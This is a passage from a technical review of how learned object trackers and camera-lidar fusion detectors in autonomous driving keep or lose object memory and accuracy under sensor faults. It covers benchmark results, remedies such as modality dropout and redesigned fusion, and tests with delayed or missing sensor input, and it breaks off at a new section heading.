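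Suppose the car ahead has a confidence of 0.8 when spray hides it. Sparse4D v3 stops reporting the car at once, because the car's new confidence is below the threshold of 0.25. The stored confidence falls more slowly. It is multiplied by 0.6 each frame, so it drops to 0.48, 0.29 and 0.17 over three frames. Most of the other stored candidates match no real object, so the car can keep its place with a low confidence. If the weakest of the 600 stored candidates has a confidence of 0.01, the car's entry survives eight frames, or four seconds on nuScenes. A car that reappears in that time can recover its old identity. Lin and colleagues chose the threshold, the decay factor and the number of stored candidates; the model did not learn them in training.

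StreamPETR records one timestamp per frame, whereas *StreamLTS* (2024), a lidar system for vehicles that share data, records one per query, so it can correct objects measured at different moments by different amounts. *MomADv2* (2026) uses a four-entry queue for past driving plans. It checks whether the earlier frames belong to the same unbroken sequence, and plans from the current frame alone if none do. As described, this check uses frame identifiers rather than image content, so a frozen image with a new identifier would pass.

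### Grids seen from above

A network can also remember places instead of objects. Bird's-eye-view (BEV) features form a grid around the vehicle, with a vector in each cell that describes what is there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, keep the grid from the previous frame and shift it to allow for the vehicle's motion. An attention layer then combines it with the new grid, and the result replaces the old one. As a formula,

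recurrent: G̃(t) = φ(G̃(t−1), G(t))

stacked: G̃(t) = φ(G(t−k), …, G(t−1), G(t))

where G is the grid from one frame's images, G̃ is the combined grid and φ is the learned operation that merges them. Other systems use the stacked version, which keeps the last k grids. It forgets everything older than k frames. The recurrent version has no such limit, since G̃(t−1) already contains traces of every frame before it. Nor does it have a deletion rule, because it stores no separate objects. A car disappears only if φ overwrites its features.

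Wang and colleagues, who designed StreamPETR, point out that shifting the memory to account for the vehicle's own motion keeps the road in place but not moving traffic. BEVFormer's attention layer samples its memory at offsets that the network predicts, so it can learn to correct for the traffic's movement. The following table shows where several memories place two objects half a second after the last good image, before the network processes the new one. Both objects were 30 metres away when the last good image was taken, and the automated vehicle has since travelled 10 metres at 20 metres per second.

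| Memory | Car ahead, also at 20 m/s | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 30 m | 20 m |
| Kalman filter, constant speed | 30 m | 20 m |
| Sparse4D v3 | 30 m | 20 m |
| StreamPETR, stored centre | 20 m | 20 m |
| BEVFormer, shifted grid | 20 m | 20 m |
| TrackFormer | last place in the image | last place in the image |

The values for the Kalman filter and Sparse4D v3 assume that their velocity estimates are correct. StreamPETR and BEVFormer rely on learned layers to correct the position of the car ahead to 30 metres. Those layers learned the correction from sequences in which a new image was always available.

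Li and colleagues train BEVFormer on clips of four frames drawn from a period of about two seconds, and apply the training signal only to the last frame. The first three frames fill the memory, but the training does not adjust the network through them. The network therefore learns to read a grid that is a few frames old, but learns only indirectly to write one that will still be useful later.

### Banks of video frames

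Video segmentation networks mark the pixels that belong to an object, starting from an example in the first frame. Networks descended from SAM 2, a widely used model of this kind, store the features and mask (the marked pixels) of each past frame in a memory bank. For a new frame, the network uses attention to look up similar features in the bank. *StreamDAM* (Chen, 2026) describes one such tracker, which always uses the original example and adds recent frames from a limited window if their masks are not empty. The lookup relies largely on appearance, so it does not correct for camera motion.

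Excluding frames with empty masks is a hand-set rule, and Chen argues that no fixed version of it can work well in all cases. If the object has gone, frames without it should stay out of the memory bank so that the network can recognise it when it returns. But the same rule discards frames that show the object's current appearance when it is present but hard to see. Chen proposes a small recurrent network that estimates whether the object is present, using inputs that include the tracker's scores, changes in the mask's area and the number of frames since the object was last found. The estimate controls which frames the tracker uses, how far back it looks and whether it outputs a mask.

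A person still sets thresholds on this estimate, using training data. A judgement of "absent" can sustain itself by keeping out frames that could correct it, so after a run of suppressed outputs, an extra rule relaxes the conditions for using a frame. Chen reports that results did not improve on many of the videos where the fixed rule did badly.

### KalmanNet and other hybrids

KalmanNet keeps the Kalman filter's motion model and replaces only the calculation of the gain K. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, describe it step by step. The filter predicts the state and the next detection as usual, but it does not compute the covariance P. When the detection arrives, the network receives four differences:

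- between this detection and the last one;
- between this detection and its prediction (the innovation);
- between the last two corrected estimates;
- between the last corrected estimate and the prediction that preceded it.

These go into three gated recurrent units, small networks that each carry a set of numbers from step to step and partly overwrite it. The first stands in for the process noise Q, the second for P and the third for the innovation's variance S, and each passes its result to the next. Each unit holds as many numbers as the matrix it replaces, which means 4, 4 and 1 for a car with a position and a speed and a sensor that measures position. The output is K, which the filter uses in the ordinary correction. Training minimises the squared error of x̂ and does not require the numbers inside the units to equal any variance.

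When detections stop, a Kalman filter's error covariance P grows, so the next detection gets a larger gain. KalmanNet can still predict the position, but two of its four inputs need a detection, so its units have nothing to process. Unless engineers add the elapsed time as an input, the network has to infer the gap from an unusually large difference between detections. It can learn to do that only from training data with gaps.

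Without a covariance, the planner receives "30 metres" with no indication of whether the margin of error is half a metre or two metres. The tracker cannot compute the statistical gate, and it cannot use position uncertainty to decide when to end a track. Engineers lose the NEES and NIS checks of whether the filter's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, along with the guarantee that stated uncertainty grows while a track coasts. The basic track-query trackers have the same limitation, since a class score of 0.6 does not measure position error.

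Several successors restore a covariance. Recursive KalmanNet, as Mehrfard and colleagues explain, calculates one part of P from the motion model and learns the part that depends on noise. Its training minimises

eᵀ P⁻¹ e + ln det P

where e is the true error of the estimate. The first term is the NEES, which penalises overconfidence. The second penalises needless caution. For a single error of 3 metres the sum is 9/P + ln P, which is lowest when P is 9 m², the square of the error. This rewards honest uncertainty, but only on average over the training data. During a gap K is zero and the calculated part becomes F P Fᵀ, so the uncertainty about speed still spreads to position. The allowance for braking or turning is in the learned part, and nothing guarantees that it is large enough for a gap longer than those in training.

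*Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026) applies the same division of labour to the existence probability r:

log-odds of r after the frame = log-odds before + m − δ + c

Here m is the support from matching detections, δ is an offset and c is a learned correction, limited in size in both directions. The network computes c from quantities such as the elapsed time, the covariance and how ambiguous the match was. If δ were 2.3, the penalty for a miss would be the same as when the detection probability is 0.9. A correction of 2 would reduce that penalty to 0.3, close to the correct value of 0.22 for a detection probability of 0.2. The tracker can therefore learn to drop undetected tracks more slowly in some situations, but the limit on c prevents it from ignoring misses entirely.

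### Why a network may not forget correctly

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training sequences. If none of those sequences contains a frozen or blank frame, two networks can score equally well in training but behave quite differently when the camera fails, and training does not favour the one that discards old information when it should. By contrast, a Kalman filter's uncertainty grows during a gap in measurements even if the filter was never tested on one, because its prediction equation adds uncertainty at each step.

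Training on clean recordings can also lead a network to keep outdated positions when the camera freezes and to lose real objects when the image goes blank. If the camera freezes in the table's parked-car example, then after half a second the memory correctly places the car at 20 metres, while the frozen image still shows it at 30. In clean recordings the newest image is the best evidence about the present, so when memory and image disagree, the memory is usually wrong. Training therefore favours the image, and the network would report 30 metres. An object without visual support in clean recordings has usually left or is hidden, and TrackFormer's training labels both cases as background. With a blank image, the scores would therefore likely fall, and the tracker would drop cars that are still there.

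A recurrent memory makes the problem worse because each output becomes part of the next input. After a few faulty frames, the memory may hold values that never occurred in training, and the network's response to them is largely unpredictable.

In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that camera-based detectors trained at a fixed frame rate lose accuracy when the interval between frames changes. Even models that explicitly correct for motion or receive the time as an input were affected. Irregular timing is a milder fault than a frozen image, so the result makes the premise more plausible but doesn't settle it.

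### Why a network could forget better than a filter

If engineers include such faults in training, a network that predicts whether an object is present can learn to account for them. It minimizes the usual loss when its output equals the frequency of presence given everything in its input. With enough data and a flexible enough network, that output approaches the correct existence probability. The formula in an engineered tracker gives the correct probability only if its assumptions about missed detections hold.

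The input also contains evidence that the standard filter does not use. Fog is visible in the image, so a network can learn that a missed detection in fog is only weak evidence that an object is gone. If many cars lose support in the same frame, attention between the queries can link the losses to a common cause, which the standard tracker cannot do. In a frozen image, parked cars and lamp posts all seem to travel with the vehicle, which is physically impossible and easy to learn as a sign of failure. If the car ahead was indicating and slowing down before spray hid it, it has probably turned off, which a constant-speed model cannot represent. Engineers could add a rule for each of these cases, but only if they anticipated it.

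Suitable mechanisms exist. *RCT-AD* (2026) updates each object's stored vector by

new memory = γ × old memory + (1 − γ) × new features

where a learned function computes γ from a reliability score. If training drives γ close to 1 for unreliable input, the memory ignores a bad frame, much as a filter does with a gain near zero. Peng and colleagues let the memory evolve continuously between frames, so that each component of it grows or shrinks at a rate the network predicts from the object's motion and the time gap. A component with a rate of −1 per second falls to 37% of its value after one second and to 14% after two. They train on randomly varied intervals, so the network has to cope with gaps of different lengths. Their training varied the timing but did not include frozen images.

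One good objection to training on simulated faults is that the network also learns from them how common faults are, and the simulated rate can be wrong. Suppose 10% of training frames are frozen, and some pattern is 20 times as likely in a frozen frame as in a live one. In training, a frame with that pattern has a 69% chance of being frozen. If only one frame in 10,000 freezes on the road, the chance is 0.2%, and a network that responds as it did in training would discard a lot of good data. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real rate, but for rare faults they often do not.

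The other objection is that a removed object and an undetected one can look identical. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), researchers removed objects that a Spot robot had recorded at eight places and sent it back to each place six times. Its vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, correctly reported the objects absent in all 48 views. But it had also reported three blue chairs absent in all six views while they were still there. The chairs' record of misses was the same in both conditions, so no rule that uses only this record can tell the two apart. A network with access to the images has more information, but the difference may not appear in them without better sensing.

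### Measurements that would tell them apart

Both expectations can be true because they concern networks trained differently. The practical questions are how badly a network trained without faults behaves when its input degrades, and whether training with faults teaches a network to forget stale information in general or only under the faults used in training. To answer them, researchers can train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with simulated faults and once without, and then test both versions on a kind of fault that was in neither training set. For example, if one version was trained on blank frames, both could be tested on frozen frames.

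Average accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose because it mixes dropped objects with outdated ones. It is more informative to compare pairs of sequences with the same sensor fault, where the car stays on the road during the fault in one and turns off the road in the other. A tracker that drops tracks after a fixed number of misses keeps the track equally long in both. A tracker that forgets based on context should keep it longer when the car stays on the road, provided that the images before or during the fault contain a clue to what the car will do. A second set of pairs can keep the number of misses the same and vary their cause, with clear air in one sequence and fog in the other.

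Researchers also need to record the network's raw scores with the hand-set deletion rule switched off. Otherwise a test of TrackFormer may measure little more than its five-frame window.

The parked car can be used to test the response to a freeze directly. Its reported distance will stay at 30 metres if the network follows the frozen image, or fall to 20 if it accounts for the vehicle's motion. The same recording shows how long the error lasts after live images return, which matters most for a recurrent grid with no limit on its memory. The response to a blackout can be tested by comparing the network's position error with that of a constant-speed prediction from the same last good frame, after half a second, one second and two seconds.

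## How much accuracy is lost when images and lidar scans are corrupted

Such paired tests are rare. Researchers have far more often measured how much accuracy a detector loses when fog, dirt or a dead sensor degrades its input. Nearly all of these tests score one frame at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about a tracker's memory, but they show which faults leave the tracker without detections, when its memory starts to matter.

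### How the tests are built

Researchers take clean, labelled recordings and use software to add a fault to the sensor data at several fixed severities. They keep the original labels because a sensor fault doesn't change where the cars are. They then run a detector trained on clean data on every version and compare the results with its score on the originals. Researchers often use five test sets, all built wholly or partly on the nuScenes recordings.

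| Test set | Year | Sensors | Types of fault | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-R | 2022 | Cameras and lidar | 7 | Vary by fault |
| nuScenes-C | 2023 | Cameras and lidar | 27 | 5 |
| RoboBEV | 2023 | Cameras | 8 | 3 |
| Robo3D | 2023 | Lidar | 8 | 3 |
| MultiCorrupt | 2024 | Cameras and lidar | 10 | 3 |

Some of the simulated faults copy failures seen on real vehicles. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), which introduced nuScenes-R, shows a recording made in the rain in which a white car returned a normal number of lidar points and a black car beside it returned almost none. One of its simulated faults therefore deletes lidar points from labelled objects. To imitate dirt, the team sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it over a camera lens, and pasted the spots onto the driving images. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns,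 Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates fog at visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres and adds matching fog to the images and lidar scans.

nuScenes-C has two siblings, KITTI-C and Waymo-C, according to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Its creators corrupted only the validation recordings, as *RoboFusion* (2024) points out, so a network trained in the usual way has never met the faults. Researchers still use these sets: *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on both KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

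### What the scores measure

The basic score is mean average precision, or mAP. A detector ranks its boxes by confidence, and a box is correct if it lies close enough to a labelled object. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all recall levels.

Suppose a detector draws five boxes in a scene with four cars, and the boxes are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector finds the first two cars at a precision of 1 and the third at 3/4, and it misses the fourth. In simplified form, its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. On nuScenes, a box is right if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, and mAP is the mean of the average precision over four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres)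 and ten classes of object. KITTI requires the boxes to overlap instead. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to the quality of the boxes that match an object:

NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × mean of (1 − min(1, error))

The mean covers five errors: in position, size, orientation, velocity, and attributes such as whether a car is parked. To compare detectors, researchers then compute

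share retained = score with the fault / score on clean data

and average it over severities and faults. Beemelmanns and colleagues call this resistance ability, and other papers have other names for the same ratio.

A detector that is more accurate on clean images does not always keep a larger share of its accuracy when the images are corrupted. In *RoboBEV* (2023), an early version of Sparse4D beat the older detector DETR3D on clean images but retained a smaller share of its accuracy under every type of corruption. Another detector, BEVerse, kept only about 12% of its accuracy in the dark. The extended study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers 33 such models.

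### Thinning the lidar and dirtying the lenses

Most of the recent papers test or modify a detector called BEVFusion. It turns the camera images and the lidar points into two bird's-eye-view grids, stacks the grids, and finds objects with layers that combine neighbouring cells. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) degraded one sensor at a time without changing the trained network. They randomly deleted between 0 and 90% of the lidar points. For the cameras, they tested a single condition, blurring the parts of each image covered by a dirt pattern from a dataset of soiled lenses.

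| Lidar points deleted | mAP, lidar only | mAP, lidar and clean cameras | Share retained with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 | 98% |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 | 93% |
| 70% | 54.7 | 62.9 | 92% |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 | 86% |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 | 73% |

The last share is the mAP that remains, 50.09 / 68.52 = 0.73. NDS falls from 71.38 to 57.94 in the same test, which leaves 81%, so the loss looks nearly a third smaller when measured by NDS. This is because half of NDS measures only the boxes that the network found. By the NDS formula, that half drops from 74 to 66, while mAP drops from 69 to 50. The thinned lidar mostly makes BEVFusion miss whole objects, and the remaining boxes are still fairly good.

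With dirty lenses and intact lidar, BEVFusion's mAP fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. The camera-only version fell from 35.6 to 20.9 with the same dirt. BEVFusion does depend more on its lidar than on its cameras, as Kumar and colleagues conclude, but their comparison exaggerates the difference because blurred patches in the images are a milder fault than losing 90% of the lidar points. According to the table, the dirty lenses lowered mAP about as much as deleting 45% of the lidar points.

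In one of their examples, with 90% of the points removed, the lidar-only version missed an object completely and detected it five labelled frames (2.5 seconds) later, when it had come closer. A longer memory would not help with this kind of fault, because a tracker cannot coast a track it has not started.

### Why losing the lidar costs more

Part of the explanation is that lidar measures distance directly, whereas a network has to infer it from an image. This is why BEVFusion scores 64.7 with lidar alone and 35.6 with cameras alone, and would lose about thirty points without lidar even if it made the best possible use of its cameras.

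*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested several fusion detectors on nuScenes-R. BEVFusion scored 66.9 mAP with clean input and 0.0 without lidar, even though all six cameras were working. A camera-only detector in the same study scored 32.6, so BEVFusion failed to use camera data that could have preserved about half of its accuracy. Six other fusion detectors, trained in the ordinary way, scored no more than 0.1 without lidar. With lidar but no cameras, BEVFusion scored 56.2.

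Training can leave a fusion network unable to make good use of its camera features when the lidar fails. On clean data, lidar is nearly always the better guide to position, so the network learns to treat camera features as an addition to lidar features. An empty lidar grid then produces a combination that never occurred in training. Other networks depend on lidar by design. TransFusion picks its candidate objects from the lidar points alone and uses the images only afterwards. Beemelmanns and colleagues give this as the reason that lidar disturbances reduce its accuracy so much.

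Partial loss of the lidar's view follows the same pattern. With the view limited to 120 degrees, a third of the circle, BEVFusion scored 20.2 mAP, close to a third of its clean score. This suggests that the network finds almost nothing where it has only cameras, though the comparison is rough because objects are not spread evenly around a vehicle. Blocking a sector, as mud on a lidar's housing does, is much more damaging than deleting points at random. BEVFusion still scored 50.1 mAP when Kumar and colleagues deleted 90% of the points evenly across the view.

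The nuScenes-R paper proposed a sensible minimum standard for fusion. When one sensor fails, the system should do no worse than a detector built for the other sensor alone. Ordinary fusion detectors fall far short of this standard when the lidar fails.

### Training with missing sensors

One remedy is modality dropout, which removes sensors at random during training. In a common setup, half of the training examples contain both camera and lidar data, a quarter contain only camera data, and a quarter contain only lidar data. The network then can't rely on lidar in every example to reduce its training error.

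When Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion with dropout, its mAP on clean data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, still far below a camera-only detector's. It did worse than the version trained without dropout under each of the other four faults in their comparison, including the loss of all cameras.

That loss does not seem to be inherent in dropout. In the same comparison, CMT, a detector trained with missing sensors from the start, scored 69.7 on clean data and 37.8 without lidar. CMT keeps each sensor's features separate and lets its object queries draw on both, so losing one sensor does not change the other's features. Some of BEVFusion's loss may also reflect a poor training schedule, since Zhang and colleagues' own improved detector scored 68.3 on clean data when they trained it in stages, but only 41.6 when they trained all of it at once with the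 same dropout.

In a much simpler setting, Ploter trained a recurrent network to locate digits drifting across a video, then cut off its input halfway through each test sequence. With one digit on screen, the average position error in the second half was 42.2 for a network trained normally and 1.5 for one trained with random gaps in its input. Training with gaps raised the error only slightly when the input was intact, from 0.72 to 0.75. With ten digits, the error after the cut was 33.3 for the normally trained network and 8.2 for the gap-trained one. Unlike most results of this kind, this one concerns memory, because the network learned to extrapolate the digits' motion without input, which it had not done when its training contained no gaps. Drifting digits are much easier to extrapolate than traffic, though.

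Training a detector with one sensor missing does not prepare it to lose the other. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the lidar during training, their detector scored 32.0 without lidar but 34.8 without cameras. When they split the removals evenly between the two sensors, it scored 32.8 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras. Training on the exact fault also helps a great deal. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the lidar's view limited to 120 degrees, a detector trained on clean data reached 29.6 mAP, while the same design reached 45.2 when its training included limited views.

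### Redesigned fusion

Four papers from 2026 change the network itself. Zhang and colleagues' design, Grace-BEV, gives BEVFusion a second camera path that never uses the lidar, and trains that path first. A small router then mixes the two:

camera grid = α × lidar-guided grid + (1 − α) × camera-only grid

Without lidar, the complete detector scores 32.8, almost exactly the same as the camera-only detector, which is enough to meet the minimum standard but not exceed it. The average α falls only from 0.81 to 0.49 when lidar is lost, so engineers could not use α as a failure alarm without further work.

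*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. The network averages the camera and lidar grids when both sensors work, and passes on the remaining grid unchanged when one is missing. The same layers process the result in either case. The network is trained on a shuffled mixture of examples with both sensors, lidar only and cameras only.

Ding and colleagues split each sensor's features into a part that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and size, and a part that only one can. One training penalty makes the two shared parts similar, and another keeps them distinct from the sensor-specific parts. A network can satisfy both penalties by outputting zeros, and using only these penalties gave worse results than BEVFusion. Adding a third training signal, which trains the network to detect objects from the shared part alone, fixed this. Three sub-networks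 then specialise in corrupted lidar data, corrupted camera images and corruption of both.

The last approach leaves a finished detector alone and inserts small correction modules at the points where it reads camera and lidar features. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, compute

repaired features = features + γ × correction

where γ starts at zero, so that the detector's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. They tried it on three fusion detectors: MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F and MoME. MoME already has separate sub-networks for sensor failures.

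| Remedy | Fault | Clean score, before → after | Score with the fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV (Zhang and colleagues) | No lidar | 66.9 → 68.3 | 0.0 → 32.8 |
| | No cameras | 66.9 → 68.3 | 56.2 → 63.6 |
| SB-BEVFusion (Essl and colleagues) | No lidar | 66.9 → 67.4 | 1.1 → 20.0 |
| | No cameras | 66.9 → 67.4 | 56.4 → 64.5 |
| Decoupled fusion (Ding and colleagues) | One lidar beam left of 32 | 68.5 → 69.5 | 11.3 → 22.8 |
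| | Heavy fog, both sensors | 68.5 → 69.5 | 58.9 → 63.9 |
| Feature repair (Thai and colleagues) | Average of 20 faults, KITTI-C | 85.9 → 86.0 | 73.7 → 77.0 |
| | No lidar, nuScenes-R | 71.2 → 70.7 | 42.4 → 42.1 |

The scores are mAP, except on KITTI-C, where they are average precision for cars. "Before" is plain BEVFusion in the first six rows, Focals Conv-F in the seventh, and MoME in the last.

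None of the remedies lowers accuracy much on clean data, and several raise it slightly. Feature repair can clean up a damaged signal but cannot restore a missing one, as its last row shows and as Thai and colleagues acknowledge. Its gains on KITTI-C come largely from weather corruptions, with the score rising from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain. The repair modules were trained on simulated image faults at the three milder severities, so some of the gain may come from having trained on similar faults. The remedies' developers produced all of these figures, including most of the "before" scores, and independent replication would make them more convincing.

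Rankings by share of clean score retained can also mislead, because a lower clean score can raise the ratio by itself, as Thai and colleagues warn. Essl and colleagues' results include an example. Across fifteen tests from MultiCorrupt, plain BEVFusion averaged an NDS of 52.7 and UniBEV, an earlier remedy, averaged 52.5. UniBEV nevertheless retained a larger share of its clean NDS, 76.6% against 74.9%, because its clean score was lower, at 68.5 against 70.3. A planner depends on the objects that the detector still finds, so the absolute score is the better guide.

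### Simulated weather and real weather

Different simulations of the same weather can give very different accuracy results. The table compares BEVFusion's mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels, in two papers from 2026.

| Source | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published results, reproduced by Thai and colleagues | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| New runs by Zhang and colleagues | 28.8 | 54.3 | 60.0 |

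Fog is the most damaging of the three weather conditions in one row and the least damaging in the other. Zhang and colleagues trained their own copy of BEVFusion and regenerated the weather from the benchmark's settings. Their copy has a similar clean score, so most of the difference probably comes from the simulated weather. Their heaviest simulated snow reduces BEVFusion to 0.5 mAP. An engineer cannot use these figures to predict how the detector would perform in a real snowstorm.

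Many tests also corrupt only one sensor's data, which overstates how robust a fusion system is. The clean sensor can compensate for the damaged one, but real weather often degrades both. Ding and colleagues tested BEVFusion with heavy simulated fog in the lidar scans alone, in the images alone, and in both. Accuracy fell by 5.2, 2.6 and 9.6 points respectively, so the combined loss was larger than the sum of the other two. With simulated snow, the losses were 3.7, 5.5 and 12.1 points. Unusually, corrupting the images in the snow test reduced accuracy more than corrupting the lidar scans.

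Recordings made in bad weather avoid the problem of simulation. Kumar and colleagues note that nuScenes has some rain but too little severe fog, rain or lens dirt for controlled tests. The DENSE dataset has much more. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that the DENSE team drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe and recorded about 12,000 samples, including real fog with a visibility of 20 to 100 metres. Other datasets, such as Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions, include recordings of snow.

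Accuracy loss is hard to measure in real weather because nobody can record the same traffic again without the fog, so a lower score may reflect a harder scene. People also have to label objects that they can barely see in the data. In a fog chamber, a hall where machines produce fog of a chosen density, the same scene can be recorded with and without fog. DENSE includes 1,500 labelled samples from one, but a chamber has room only for short distances and a few staged objects.

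Researchers could probably check the simulations directly by running one detector on simulated and real fog of equal visibility and comparing how much accuracy it loses in each, ideally with the chamber recordings as a link between the two. MultiCorrupt's heaviest fog has a visibility of 50 metres, which is within DENSE's range, but its two lighter levels are milder than any of the real fog in DENSE. Until someone runs this comparison, the benchmarks are better evidence of why a design fails than of how often it will fail on the road. For example, BEVFusion finds nothing without lidar because of how it was trained, and that result does not depend on how realistic the simulated fog is.

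### Braking tests on a track

Track tests of production cars measure how degraded sensor input affects the car's driving. In 2021 AAA, the American motoring association, tested automatic emergency braking while a device sprayed water over the windscreen in front of the camera. Cars approaching a stationary vehicle hit it in 17% of runs at 25 miles per hour and in 33% at 35. In the same simulated rain, lane-keeping systems let the cars leave their lane 69% of the time. Those cars are now several model years old, so the results are weak evidence about current products. The test also simulated rain only partly, because it wetted the glass but did not fill the air with rain or spray.

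A more recent track test found a failure that none of the five test sets includes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tested the pedestrian braking of three cars at night and published the results in January 2025. Two did badly when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing.

A braking test covers everything between the sensor and the wheels, including the tracker's memory, so a collision cannot show which part failed. The detector may have missed the car, the tracker may have dropped it, or the planner may have waited for a more confident track.

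### What an average over frames leaves out

Two detectors with the same mAP can affect tracking differently. Suppose each detects the car ahead in 70 of 100 frames, at ten frames per second, and the tracker keeps a track for one second after the last detection. If the 30 misses are scattered one at a time, the tracker never loses the car. If they are consecutive, the tracker drops the car after one second and the planner has no record of it for the next two.

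The benchmarks seldom produce realistic blocks. Most of them apply a constant level of fog or noise to a whole recording, so there is no moment when the fault begins or ends. MultiCorrupt does switch cameras off and on, but it decides separately for each frame. Even at the highest severity, where each camera has a 60% chance of being off, an outage lasts only 2.5 frames on average. A camera with a broken cable stays dark. (Frozen frames need tests of their own.)

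mAP also ignores how confident the detector is, because it depends only on the order of the boxes. If fog halved every confidence score, mAP would not change at all. Yet a tracker that ends tracks below a fixed score of 0.4, as TrackFormer does, would lose every car whose score had been between 0.4 and 0.8.

The score also doesn't distinguish stale boxes from other false positives. A box left where a car used to be counts the same as a box around a patch of spray, although only the first is a failure to drop an old track.

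Even a single frame contains older lidar data. Like many users of nuScenes, Essl and colleagues make each scan denser by merging the last ten sweeps, which cover nearly half a second. They correct the old points for the vehicle's own motion but not for the motion of other objects, so a car crossing ahead at 10 metres per second still leaves a trail of points more than 4 metres long. mAP does not show whether the network places the car at the correct end of that trail.

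## Tests with late, frozen and missing input

The trail behind a crossing car is a mild case of old data, because the merged scan still includes current points. Researchers have also delayed a sensor's entire output, repeated its last frame or blanked it. These tests come closest to showing whether learned perception keeps outdated content, but most measure detection rather than tracking.

### One sensor runs late

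Fan and colleagues at Zoox logged half an hour of sensor timing on a vehicle in a busy scene, which they chose to strain the vehicle's computers. The cameras and lidars share a clock, but the newest image or lidar scan to reach the detector was sometimes a full frame (0.1 seconds) late.

The position error from a delay is the object's speed multiplied by the delay. An object moving at 15 metres per second is 3 metres from where a 200-millisecond-old image shows it, or 1.5 metres if the image is 100 milliseconds old.

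The Zoox detector searches each camera image for objects, with lidar and radar points projected onto it. Each point has a time offset, which is the image's capture time minus the point's own. Fan and colleagues trained two versions, both with this offset in the input. They trained the baseline on synchronised data only, and for the other version they added about one stale example for every eighty ordinary ones. To make a stale example, they randomly shifted the image's fetch time by up to 0.1 seconds and left the lidar scan and the labels unchanged.

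The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Version and input | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, synchronised | 52.8 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Baseline, camera 0.1 s late | 36.6 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| Baseline, no camera | 52.9 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Trained with delays, synchronised | 52.4 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
| Trained with delays, camera 0.1 s late | 52.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |

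The baseline performs much worse with a late image than with no image. Fan and colleagues randomly blanked sensors during training, so it could work without a camera, but it never trained on camera input that was present but wrong. Its input included a time offset that revealed the delay, but this was not enough without training examples to teach it what an unusual offset means.

The added examples restored nearly all of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on synchronised data. When Fan and colleagues raised the proportion of these examples to about one in five, accuracy fell in both conditions, which supports the concern about training on faults far more often than they occur. The test was also easy, because its 0.1-second delay was the largest in the training data. Fan and colleagues recommend dropping a sensor when its data is more than about 0.15 seconds old, but they warn that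 dropping the lidar reduces accuracy far more than dropping the camera. Their network processes one frame at a time, so the tests did not measure any effect on tracks.

### Old lidar and outdated boxes

Late lidar data does more damage than late camera images when a detector takes its geometry from lidar. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate tampering in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, but an ordinary fault could cause the same delays. On KITTI, delaying the lidar by one frame (0.1 seconds) cut the car mAP of the fusion detector MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7. Camera delays made almost no difference. In one example with the lidar five frames late, the predicted boxes moved towards where the objects had been, although the camera image was current. A learned detector can therefore report outdated positions even when its input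 includes newer evidence.

The scoring probably exaggerates the fall. KITTI usually requires a 70% overlap between a car's box and its label, and a box for a four-metre car fails that test once it is about 0.7 metres out lengthways. A delay of 0.1 seconds causes that much error at a relative speed of 7 metres per second. Many of the cars counted as missed may have had a box slightly behind their true position, which is a less dangerous error than having no box.

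On nuScenes, BEVFusion scored 88.8 for cars with current data, 30.5 with the lidar one frame late, and 9.6 with both camera and lidar one frame late. The last score is probably so low because the boxes describe an earlier moment. A conflict between the sensors cannot explain it, because they agree with each other when both are one frame late.

The tracking results from the same study seem to show the opposite. MMF-JDT, a network that detects and tracks cars together, lost 73% of its MOTA when the camera was three frames late, but only 1.4% when camera and lidar were both five frames late. Boxes half a second old should miss most moving cars, so the study probably scored them against labels from the delayed frames. If so, the 1.4% loss means that the tracker stays consistent on a uniformly late stream, not that its tracks are current. With random delays, which break the order of the frames,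 the loss was 60.5%.

### A repeated scan

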